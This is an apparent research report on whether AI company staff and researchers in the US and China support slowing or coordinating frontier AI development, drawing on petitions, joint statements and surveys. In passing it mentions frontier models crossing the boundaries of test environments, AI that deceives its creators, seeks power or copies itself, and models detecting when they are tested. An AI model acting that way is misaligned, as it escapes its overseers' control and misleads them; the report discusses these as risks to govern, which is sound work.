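Nicholas Joseph's comment is especially informative because his job, leading pretraining at Anthropic, is to make models more capable. He wrote that models do more of the work there every month, including designing and analysing experiments. He was not sure whether or where this would level off, and thought it prudent to be able to slow down.

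The signatories disagreed on what slowing down means. Grace Atwood of Anthropic thought it required only that companies direct more of their abilities towards safety, not that they do less research and development. Under her definition, a company could slow down without delaying the training of its next model.

Alex Zhao of OpenAI thought that American companies could coordinate fairly easily, but that an arms race with China would push everyone to take excessive risks. His colleague Dylan Moore was more concerned that the United States would lose its edge, so he would support pacing only if it bound other countries too. Michael Thiessen of Google was more hopeful, writing that China had "indicated a desire to collaborate on safety and governance".

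A few people worried that measures to pace AI development could themselves cause harm. Luke Drago of Thinking Machines wrote that many proposals for a pause would "centralize control of AI into a few hands". He still signed because he thought people would design a worse system if they waited for a crisis. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI pointed out that if rules covered only public models, companies could keep their most advanced systems private, where only a few people could use them and outsiders could not examine them. Joshua Achiam, also at OpenAI, hoped the tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

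Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wanted much more government involvement and asked for binding regulation immediately, because she thought the risks too serious to leave to "voluntary industry commitments alone". An anonymous Meta employee also wanted legislation, despite believing that people exaggerate how good frontier models are at hacking. They worried that even a moderately capable model could attack poorly secured hospitals around the clock, without the human labour such attacks used to need.

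Jacob Coxon also signed, six weeks before he resigned. Surraco and Achiam might well take opposite sides on an actual bill. The statement is broad enough for politicians to read their own positions into it. In *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition*, US congressman Gottheimer (2026) backed it while calling for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", which the statement does not contain.

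The comments also date from a single day. In August, thezvi reported in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people had grown far more alarmed as they learned how OpenAI had been training its models. Some who wanted only to have the option in July may have wanted to use it a few weeks later.

### Nate Soares's case against the soft wording

Nate Soares, who leads MIRI, thinks building superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and then criticised it clause by clause. thezvi prints most of his critique with replies.

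Soares objected to the opening sentence because, in his view, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he argued, the authorities would close it at once, and nobody would start by praising the better commutes. thezvi agreed that this was the weakest sentence. The comparison is limited because no single authority can halt AI development everywhere the way a city can close a bridge, and the signatories were asking for help with that problem.

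Soares also thought that readers would take "emerging risks" to mean models escaping from test environments, while many signatories would have in mind future AI that replaces humanity. thezvi replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and correct, because it let people sign without agreeing on how bad things could get.

Another complaint, from Soares, was that mentioning security measures and oversight made the problem sound manageable with ordinary methods. He considers both futile against a superintelligence that can improve itself. For thezvi, both are necessary even if they are not enough, and getting people to accept the necessary steps comes first.

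Soares would have written that society may need the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". thezvi also preferred this version, but believed that many people wouldn't have signed a statement containing the word "stop". He was probably right. viemccoy signed the published statement while declaring, "I'm not in favor of stopping", and called it the first letter of its kind that seemed reasonable. Song and Sawyer probably wouldn't have signed Soares's version either.

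*A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a letter from 13 current and former staff of frontier AI companies, was blunter and said that losing control of AI systems could result in human extinction. It also criticised the signatories' own employers and came out two years before AI wrote most of Anthropic's code, so the wording about extinction can explain only part of the difference in numbers.

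Because the statement is mildly worded, a person can sign it while feeling only mildly concerned, as Hadfield's comment suggests. The number of signatures is therefore poor evidence for thezvi's claim that many employees "are terrified of what might happen next", though some certainly are. It is much better evidence that staff want governments to prepare. If the organisers aimed to get that preparation started, they chose their words well. But 200 signatures on Soares's version would have given the public a better idea of how dangerous frontier staff think AI is.

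### Self-interest and regulatory capture

The other main criticism is that the companies are self-interested. "It is their company. They could just stop," wrote Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Next Web. In September David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, said much the same to Amodei and Altman after both had called for pacing. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier and can slow down without anyone's permission, according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). If they insisted on new rules first, he would see that as "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to bend regulation to serve their own interests.

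This reply to the July statement applies to only a handful of the signatories. An engineer or a recruiter can quit but can't halt a training run. Amodei could halt one at Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist could at least argue for halting one at OpenAI, but neither can stop a rival.

Sacks's point about the duopoly is stronger. If two companies are well ahead of everyone else, an agreement between them would slow much of the frontier without a treaty. Stephanie Chan of Google and Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who both signed, named antitrust law as an obstacle because it restricts agreements between competitors. Sacks thought the companies were using antitrust as an excuse to form a cartel. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, partly agreed with the critics. He signed to help make it common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, but he also wanted companies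 to start designing the coordination mechanisms voluntarily before the government got involved.

Pacing could help or hurt the leading companies, depending on its design. If a government capped model capabilities, rivals could catch up with a leader that had already reached the cap. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would stay ahead. Expensive audits would also be harder for a startup to afford than for Google. The July statement contains no cap, audit or licence, so it can't by itself protect any company from competition. But the signatories left the details open, so companies may be able to shape them later. OpenAI had already helped with the statement's wording.

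Critics on the left focus on this last danger. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argues that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable for both defining the dangers and writing the rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a similar objection to Amodei's September proposal. He agreed that an unrestrained race is likely to produce the worst outcomes, but asked whether the industry should police itself, especially when Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. These critics object to who would write the rules, not to having rules. Some signatories shared their worry, including Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, who described his support as "conflicted" because he was "firmly opposed to regulatory capture".

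OpenAI may also have given up little by endorsing the statement. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier", Microsoft and other companies had published a letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. OpenAI later signed that letter too, according to Willison, while Anthropic did not. The letter is about access to models and the statement is about preparing to slow frontier development, so they do not contradict each other. In practice, though, open models make pacing harder as they approach the frontier, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

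Another objection was that American restraint would help China. The Next Web quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who saw no reason for China to hold back if American companies did. The signatories had asked for an international effort partly for this reason. Ilya Sutskever, the head of Safe Superintelligence, wrote when he signed that pacing "works only if it is done internationally". Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with, since the two could bring many other countries along, but Sacks considered it very unlikely that China would agree.

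## What AI researchers and companies in China say

Sacks thought China was very unlikely to agree to slow down. Whether it would agree depends partly on what the people who study and build AI in China think, but most of the surveys and letters that journalists cite contain very little about their views.

### How few people in China the surveys reach

Several studies leave out Chinese companies by design. The five companies that Field and colleagues count as frontier are all American-owned, and so are the six whose employees AIWI is surveying. Bao questioned only scientists at American institutions. Of the 1,134 people on the first-day list for "Pacing the Frontier", all but 18 worked for four American companies.

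Other surveys were international. The UCL team heard from researchers in more than 90 countries, and the Delphi panel came from 37, but these totals don't show how many respondents were in China. The closest result to a Chinese one is from the 2023 AI Impacts survey, where respondents who had studied in Asia gave a higher median, 10%. But Asia also includes India, Japan and South Korea, and many people who studied there have since moved abroad. Nobody seems to have run a comparable survey of AI researchers in China.

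The remaining evidence is mostly public statements. Professors, executives and officials may have different reasons for calling AI dangerous, although some Chinese scientists also advise the government.

### Red lines that Chinese and Western scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are meetings of Chinese and Western scientists that end with a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin started them in 2023. Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University, won the Turing Award, the highest prize in his field. Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. The nonprofit behind the meetings takes no money from AI companies, according to the organisers' page, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*.

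| Meeting | AI company staff who signed | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | None | Coordinated research and policies to prevent unacceptable risks |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Zhang Peng (Zhipu), Li Hang (ByteDance), Tian Tian (RealAI) | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Tang Jie (Zhipu), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | Emergency agreements between states, safety guarantees from developers, research on verification |
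| Shanghai, July 2025 | Zhu Yibo (StepFun), Tian Tian (RealAI), Sam Bowman (Anthropic) | Mandatory safety evaluations, red lines that others can verify, AI that is safe by design |

The signatory lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world* are short. About 25 people at Chinese institutions signed at least one of these four statements, and only five of them worked at AI companies. Bowman was the only signatory who worked at an American frontier company.

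In Beijing, the signatories wanted to prohibit AI systems that seek power, deceive their creators, or help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. According to Silicon UK, they also wanted to bar any system from copying or improving itself unless humans explicitly approved and helped. A company whose engineers approved and helped with every step of automated AI research would not break this rule, however fast the research went. The rule is meant to keep humans in charge, while "Pacing the Frontier" is also about speed.

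The Venice meeting was about how to enforce the red lines, according to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* sets out the proposals, which include registering models and agreeing on "tripwires", warning signs that would trigger a response. The signatories also wanted more research into how to check safety claims, including claims made by states. In Shanghai they also proposed an international body to coordinate standards and verification.

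The fifth statement, from London in April 2026, focuses on more immediate dangers. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints the full text. The signatories predict that people with minimal resources will gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. Biological misuse comes next, and loss of control appears mainly as a later risk that the world should prepare for.

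The London signatories said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. They wanted governments and developers to agree on levels of hacking ability above which a model would need testing, and possibly a delay, before release. They also wanted a legal agreement to support these limits, because they thought voluntary promises were not enough. These proposals are more demanding than anything in the July statement. But delaying a release would not necessarily slow training, and a company could still use the unreleased model to help build its successor.

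These statements are good evidence that several of China's best-known AI scientists take catastrophic risk seriously and want international limits. They can't show how common that view is, because the organisers choose whom to invite. The chief executive and chief scientist of Zhipu, now called Z.ai, both signed. The chief scientist, Tang Jie, also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines as an individual. It urges governments to agree on enforceable limits by the end of 2026.

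### The World Internet Conference report

Far more Chinese companies took part in the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November. Its contributors include people from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and MiniMax, as well as Chinese state media, foreign universities and a UNESCO office. None are listed from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Zhipu, which also build leading Chinese models. Zeng Yi, who heads an AI safety institute in Beijing, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. Both had signed IDAIS statements.

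The writing group sorted risks into five areas and considered three the most pressing: crime and other misuse, false information, and failures in critical systems such as hospitals and power grids. The fourth covers slow social effects, such as lost jobs. The fifth, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks", includes loss of control and AI that deceives people or copies itself.

This order resembles the answers to the UCL survey and is just as easy to misread. The group judged urgency by how much harm is already happening, how fast it spreads and how little time remains to intervene, so a risk can seem less urgent even if it would be far worse. The group called the likelihood of a catastrophe uncertain. It also cited OpenAI's Hugging Face incident as a documented case of frontier models crossing the boundaries of a test environment.

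The Chinese report says humanity has no rigorous scientific guarantee of keeping superintelligence under control. It says work that could lead to superintelligence "should be approached cautiously until adequate safety and controllability have been established". The October 2025 letter set a similar condition for lifting a ban, whereas the report would let companies continue the work cautiously until the condition is met.

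The group made five requests. Two concern better rules for AI agents and open models, and help for countries with fewer resources. The other three are closer to what frontier staff in the United States have discussed:

- Coordinated evaluation, so that test results from different countries are comparable.
- Coordinated verification, starting with a review of companies' safety commitments and going on to tests of their systems. The group also suggested exploring technical checks such as hardware attestation, in which a chip helps to prove what software it is running.
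- Incident reporting across borders, including near misses, with joint emergency exercises.

Few of the 24 countries the group assessed are ready for the last of these. Six had fairly stable arrangements for reporting and sharing incidents, and seven had them for sharing risk information or holding exercises across borders.

The report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the position of any individual, institution or country, so none of this is the official view of Alibaba or Tencent. A contributor may also have only commented on a draft. Still, people at these companies were willing to be named in a document that discusses human extinction, though this would be more informative if we knew what they had written.

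### The Singapore Consensus

Staff from Chinese and American companies also worked together on the *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026). It has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, as well as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

One of their research priorities was loss of control and the oversight of automated AI development. They wanted tests that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested, secure access for independent evaluators, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. The frontier staff whom Field and colleagues interviewed had similar worries.

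The contributors describe the document as a scientific consensus and say it is not a policy document. They argue that sharing such research benefits everyone "at little to no competitive cost". That helps explain why rivals could agree on it, but it also makes their agreement weak evidence that they would accept measures requiring them to give something up.

The IDAIS statements, the World Internet Conference report and the Singapore Consensus are not independent samples of Chinese opinion, because a fairly small group of people does much of this work. Xue Lan and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua took part in all three, as did Hu Naying of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated research institute.

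### What Chinese companies have promised

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance organised companies to sign an "Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitment", according to the World Internet Conference report. Several companies have also published safety papers. Baidu's paper covers the security of AI infrastructure, Alibaba Cloud's covers the security of its model platform, and Tencent's covers the safety and ethics of large models.

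The writing group cited OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta as examples of companies whose frameworks use capability thresholds, which define the dangerous abilities that would require stronger safeguards. It cited no Chinese company. The closest Chinese example in the report is a risk management framework by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a consultancy. Some Chinese companies may have thresholds that the short list of citations left out, and the American thresholds are largely voluntary. The group also noted that outsiders can't easily tell from a company's own statements whether it has put its safeguards in place.

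Senior executives in China's AI industry have generally not called for a slowdown, according to Bloomberg reporting in Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. Ordinary employees there also seem to have signed no equivalent of "Pacing the Frontier". This is hard to interpret, as is the silence of the Americans who did not sign, and some people in China may fear trouble with the authorities. The five company signatories of IDAIS statements show only that some people in the industry are concerned about catastrophe.

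### Chinese reactions to calls for a slowdown

"Pacing the Frontier" seems to have drawn little public response in China. A stronger reaction came in September, after Amodei proposed slowing frontier development while tightening restrictions on Chinese AI companies. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state newspaper China Daily called the push "self-serving" and objected that a global safety framework without China would not be global, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. Experts quoted in Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, argued that Americans on both sides of the debate wanted to contain China.

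These comments are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to an even-handed agreement. Amodei proposed the slowdown and the restrictions in the same essay, so China could hardly welcome the slowdown without seeming to accept the restrictions. The July signatories asked for an international effort without proposing such restrictions.

On the day the editorial appeared, a Chinese standards body released an updated safety framework drafted under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework identifies a tendency towards "recursive self-improvement" and calls for vigilance over whether AI may develop beyond human control, the same danger Amodei had described.

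In November, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay on AI risk. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion could even threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. An essay in a party journal shows what the leadership allows people to say, and perhaps what it wants officials to think about, but it does not commit the government to any measure.

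Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI, warned in 2025 that self-improving AI could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Premier Li Qiang calling for a global framework "as soon as possible", and another Chinese statement that mankind should be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". MIRI wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence and was looking for encouraging quotations, so its collection probably makes China look more receptive than it is.

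Several prominent Chinese scientists oppose a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong, Gao Wen, who directs a major laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national AI advisory committee, said that "development is paramount". Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* reports that he would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads an AI strategy institute and contributed to the World Internet Conference report, thought evidence and the market should determine the pace of development, rather than powerful people with vested interests. Xue Lan was more cautious. He warned that companies may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they set for it. If he is right, Gao's approach has a serious weakness, because regulators would have to recognise dangerous systems before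 anyone built them.

### Where the two sides ask for the same thing

Leading scientists in China and the West share a concern about losing control of AI, and Chinese officials increasingly describe the danger in similar terms. There is too little evidence to say whether Chinese companies share this concern. The evidence also doesn't show whether a typical engineer in Beijing is as worried as one in San Francisco.

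The requests are most similar on verification. Many of the pacing tools that the July signatories wanted would depend on it. The Venice signatories asked for research on verification, and the World Internet Conference group suggested technical checks. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua, Dong calls on Chinese and American scientists to develop independent checks that would not expose companies' models or trade secrets.

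People on both sides also support testing before release and some limits on biological misuse. The London signatories wanted mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from ordering the parts of a dangerous virus. A Chinese arms control association and an American nonprofit have also published the CACDA-NTI Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity.

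There is no comparable agreement on slowing development. Gao and Gong rejected a slowdown, the Foreign Ministry attacked a proposal that combined one with restrictions on China, and the IDAIS signatories asked for red lines and delayed releases instead. Many who signed the July statement were also undecided about a slowdown, so their views may be closer to those of their Chinese counterparts than Amodei's are to China Daily's.

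Governments have gone further on incident reporting than on any other measure. After Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in September, China and the United States announced a dialogue on AI risks and a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents, though the status of both is unclear. Gong wants the two countries to put the mechanism into practice, which means first agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents each side must report.

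## Which coordination measures insiders support when asked

Incident reporting, which China and the United States have said they will set up, is one of the least controversial measures among insiders. In 2023, 49 of 51 experts on AI safety and policy, about half of them from AI companies, agreed that companies should report accidents and near misses to governments and to each other. Insiders are much more divided over slowing AI down.

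Most surveys on these measures took place between 2019 and 2024, before AI wrote most of the code at a company like Anthropic. They are better evidence of which measures insiders preferred than of how many insiders would support each one today.

### More attention to safety

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of 524 conference authors. Zhang and colleagues asked 284 of them how much the technology industry, academics and governments should prioritise AI safety research "relative to today". Of those 284, 68% answered "more" or "much more", and only 5% wanted less.

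In 2016, 47% of conference authors wanted more safety research. This result is hard to compare with the 2019 one, because the 2016 question covered only research aimed mainly at reducing risks, while the 2019 question also included making systems "more robust" and "more trustworthy". AI Impacts used almost exactly the 2016 definition again in 2023, and 70% of 1,329 respondents wanted more safety research, so support probably did grow.

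Researchers can also support more safety research without having to stop anything, and may even receive some of the money. AI Impacts found less enthusiasm when it asked people to compare safety with other work. It described the alignment problem, the danger that an advanced AI does exactly what people ask for instead of what they want, and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. But respondents did not generally think that working on it now was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

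### Verification, testing and transparency

None of these surveys asked insiders whether they wanted better verification tools. The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are evidence that some frontier staff do, but they don't show what share. One frontier researcher told Field and colleagues that it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify that they are following rules on automated AI research, which could be a reason to want better tools or to give up on the rules.

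There is much more evidence on testing and transparency. *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023) reports a survey that the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, ran in April and May 2023. Of the 92 experts invited, 51 took part. They rated up to 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, from −2 ("strongly disagree") to 2 ("strongly agree"). The survey used "AGI labs" to mean companies that aim to build AGI, as well as Microsoft and Meta.

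| What companies should do | Share who agreed | Average, company staff | Average, academia and civil society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission outside audits before deploying powerful models | 98% | 1.80 | 1.82 |
| Report accidents and near misses to governments and other companies | 96% | 1.71 | 1.68 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 78% | 0.87 | 1.32 |
| Notify a government body before deploying powerful models | 73% | 0.55 | 1.23 |
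| Let researchers from other companies examine powerful models before deployment | 59% | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| Notify other companies before deploying powerful models | 42% | 0.72 | 0.36 |

Company staff were less keen than the others on involving governments and keener on opening their models to rivals, but the difference was not statistically significant on any single statement. The gap on notifying governments is about two standard errors, and with 50 statements, two or three gaps of that size would be likely even if both groups had the same views. The pattern could be chance, or it could mean that company staff trust fellow engineers more than officials.

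Across the whole list, company staff agreed more than academics (an average of 1.54 versus 1.16). GovAI reports this difference as statistically significant, but its test treated each rating as if it came from a different person, which makes the difference look more certain than it is.

The statements covered what companies should do, not whether governments should force them to do it. The 98% who agreed could include people who think every company should pay for outside audits but would oppose a law requiring them. The statements also didn't specify who would do the audit, what would count as passing, or what would happen to a company that failed. GovAI's team suspected that this vagueness raised agreement, and called it "a feature, not a bug" because the details could come later.

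The choice of experts probably raised agreement too. GovAI looked for people with a record of work in AI safety and governance, so its 25 company respondents were not typical engineers. Of the 33 people who let GovAI publish their names, eleven worked at Google DeepMind and one at Anthropic.

One measure appears in both surveys, in slightly different forms. In 2019, 59% of conference authors agreed that research institutions should practise "pre-publication review", a serious discussion of possible harms before publishing risky work. In the GovAI survey, 98% agreed that companies should review research internally for potential harms before publishing it. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, which may have changed some minds. But the 2019 respondents were also told to consider the time this would take researchers, and they had not been selected for an interest in safety. Both differences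 would tend to lower support. Ordinary frontier engineers might therefore agree with GovAI's list much less than its respondents did.

The 25 interviews from 2025 also suggest support for transparency, though less clearly than the abstract implies. Field and colleagues write there that "almost all" participants favoured transparency-based measures, but in their results they count five who clearly preferred transparency to rigid limits, often without being asked directly. The other 20 may have favoured transparency too, but the paper does not show this. The most common proposals were mandatory reports on how far AI has taken over AI research, more outside visibility into models that companies use only internally, and meaningful human oversight.

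### From "should" to "must"

Among AI experts living in the United States, 56% were more concerned that the US government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much, as were about six in ten American adults. These figures come from *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), a Pew Research Center report based on surveys of 1,013 experts and 5,410 adults in the second half of 2024. The experts had written papers for, or presented at, one of 21 AI conferences.

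The two groups differed far more in their enthusiasm for AI. Among the experts, 47% were more excited than concerned about its growing use in daily life, compared with 11% of the public. Enthusiasm for AI therefore doesn't rule out support for regulating it.

The Pew question did not mention any particular rule or catastrophe, so the 56% would include an expert who wants strict rules on hiring software and none on frontier models. When experts rated specific concerns, 70% were highly worried about people getting inaccurate information from AI and 55% about biased decisions.

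Many experts also doubted that the government or companies would handle AI well. In *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (2025), another chapter of the Pew report, 53% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 55% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Experts at universities were more likely to lack confidence in companies (60%) than those at private companies (39%). If company staff trust companies more, they may also see less need to turn good practice into law.

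#### The staff letter on SB 1047

In 2024, AI company staff had a specific bill to support or oppose, California's SB 1047. It applied to developers of the most advanced AI systems, those costing more than $100 million, according to the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*. It also protected whistleblowers. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" and noted that companies would need neither a licence nor a government agency's permission before training a model. The bill was much closer to mandatory precautions than to a slowdown.

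OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that it would slow innovation. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wanted federal rules instead of "a patchwork of state laws", according to Digital Trends. Two former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in a public letter that Congress had explicitly said it was unwilling to pass meaningful AI regulation (Saunders and Kokotajlo 2024). They contrasted OpenAI with Anthropic, which had asked for changes and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial overall.

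On 9 September 2024, current and former employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement supporting the bill. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that it was "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* counts 113 signatories, 37 of whom worked for companies that opposed the bill.

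Those 37 people, about a third of the signatories, went further than GovAI's respondents by supporting a law that would bind their own employer, which was publicly arguing against it. That makes their support more convincing than an answer in an anonymous survey, but they were a tiny fraction of the companies' employees. The statement they signed named biological weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure as the dangers, so someone could sign it without believing that AI might escape human control.

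California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, according to *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

"Pacing the Frontier" is a more recent appeal by staff to a government. Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200 signatories the day after its release, over ten times as many as had signed the SB 1047 statement. Staff had probably become more worried in the two years between the statements. But OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement, and it imposed no duties on them, so the larger count doesn't show that ten times as many employees would now support a law their employer opposes.

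### Slower progress

The most direct question about pace comes from AI Impacts, which in 2023 asked conference authors what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them "most optimistic for humanity's future", assuming any change in speed affected all projects equally.

| Preferred rate | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Much faster | 15.6% |
| Somewhat faster | 22.8% |
| Current speed | 26.9% |
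| Somewhat slower | 29.9% |
| Much slower | 4.8% |

About 35% wanted slower progress and 38% wanted faster progress. The assumption meant that nobody would lose ground to a rival by slowing down, which should have made a slowdown more attractive, but almost two thirds did not choose it. Fear of rivals therefore can't have been the only reason researchers in 2023 did not want a slowdown. Many presumably wanted the benefits of AI sooner.

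The question was about optimism, though, not policy. A researcher might think slower progress would be best and still oppose a treaty because it would give governments too much power. Another might be happy with the current speed but want a way to slow down in an emergency.

"Current speed" also meant the speed of 2023. If progress is faster now, people who were content with the 2023 pace could want a slowdown today without having changed their minds. Counting all of them with those who already wanted slower progress would give 62%. That is an upper limit on this effect, not an estimate of current opinion, because some would surely have got used to the faster pace.

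GovAI asked about two ways for companies to limit their own pace. 80% of respondents agreed that companies should increase the computing power for their largest training runs only gradually. Only 57% agreed that companies should not deploy models much more capable than any existing ones, and 16% disagreed, the most disagreement with any of the 50 statements. The first rule does not define "gradually", while the second could stop a company from releasing its best product. Company staff rated the second rule higher on average than other respondents did (0.89 compared with 0.42), but again the difference could easily be due to chance.

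Neither statement mentioned what rivals would do. Participants at a workshop GovAI held alongside the survey listed rivals' behavior as an obstacle, since companies might give up profits for safety only if their competitors did too. Such conditional support is central to the debate, but none of these studies asked frontier staff whether they would accept a slowdown at their own company if competitors slowed down too.

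### Pauses and red lines

Support for a pause looks surprisingly high. In the GovAI survey, 47 of 51 people (92%, slightly below the 93% that *Coordinated Pausing* quotes) agreed that companies should pause development "if sufficiently dangerous capabilities are detected". Fewer agreed that companies should tell a government about a new model, which would cost far less than a pause, so cost alone does not explain the answers. The vague word "sufficiently" probably made agreement easier.

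Company staff were less enthusiastic, with an average of 1.36 compared with 1.91 for academia and civil society. The published averages imply that 22 of the 25 company respondents agreed with the statement, as did all 22 people in the other group. Both people who disagreed worked at AI companies. So even among safety-minded company staff, a few had doubts about a pause with a very flexible trigger. The survey did not cover an immediate pause regardless of test results.

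A red line would make the trigger explicit. Field and colleagues found their interviewees divided on red lines for automated AI research, and even supporters saw problems. A forecasting researcher said that the more concrete a red line is, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to prevent. For example, a rule against AI passing a certain coding test is easy to check, but the test could flag harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

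People also worried about timing. One interviewee said that drawing a red line too early could block useful work, while drawing it too late would make it useless when needed. A former frontier researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". A crude rule will sometimes be wrong, but everybody can see whether a company has broken it.

An optional interview question came closest to asking frontier staff about an international agreement. It described a treaty under which AI systems "should not be able to copy or improve themselves autonomously" and asked whether this was good or bad and what could go wrong. Some interviewees also heard a similar red line from the Beijing meeting of Chinese and Western scientists. The paper does not report a count of the answers, and a count would need careful interpretation because asking what could go wrong invites objections.

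### Prohibitions

None of the surveys of insiders described here included a question about prohibiting superintelligence, but a study on a different subject gives a hint of how AI researchers react to bans. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), about 250 researchers used a scale from −2 to 2 to rate possible responses to AI that has experiences of its own, such as feelings.

The researchers were fairly positive about developers adopting safeguards now, with an average of 0.79. Support for governments passing regulation now averaged −0.09, compared with 0.81 among the public, and support for a government ban averaged −0.91. The researchers disliked even more the idea that governments should never regulate such systems, which averaged −1.17. They seem to have wanted something between a ban and no regulation, but did not agree on what it should be. Fear of extinction is a stronger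 reason for a ban than uncertainty about whether a machine has feelings, so the averages for superintelligence could be quite different.

Researchers can firmly oppose building something when it is specific enough. In the 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 74% opposed researchers in their country working on lethal autonomous weapons for its military. Once a person activates them, these weapons choose and fire at targets on their own. About 31% said they would resign or threaten to resign if their own organisation decided to develop such weapons. Respondents rated the importance of treaties against the misuse of these weapons at an average of 2.47 out of 3.

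In 2018, about 3,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse images for the US military, and Google decided not to renew the contract. Of the researchers surveyed, 59% supported that decision and 9% opposed it.

Most AI researchers don't work on autonomous weapons, so they lose very little by opposing them. A ban on superintelligence, by contrast, would forbid what several frontier companies are trying to build. The 2019 answers show that researchers accept the principle of refusing to build a dangerous technology, but not how many would apply it to their own work.

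### Who should run an agreement

Support for a measure can also depend on who would enforce it. Zhang and colleagues asked researchers how much they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI "in the best interests of the public", on a scale from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal).

| Organisation | Average trust, 2019 |
|---|---|
| Non-governmental scientific organisations | 2.12 |
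| An intergovernmental AI research body, similar to the physics laboratory CERN | 2.08 |
| European Union | 1.98 |
| United Nations | 1.74 |
| OpenAI | 1.50 |
| DeepMind | 1.37 |
| Google | 1.35 |
| US government | 0.94 |
| Facebook (now Meta) | 0.58 |
| Chinese government | 0.38 |

The researchers trusted international and scientific bodies most, which is encouraging for a global agreement. But most of those bodies had never had to stop a company from training a model, and an organisation is easier to trust before it has made an unpopular decision. The two governments that could do most to enforce a slowdown ranked near the bottom in trust. Trust in OpenAI may have changed a great deal, because at the time it was a small company that had only just stopped being a pure nonprofit.

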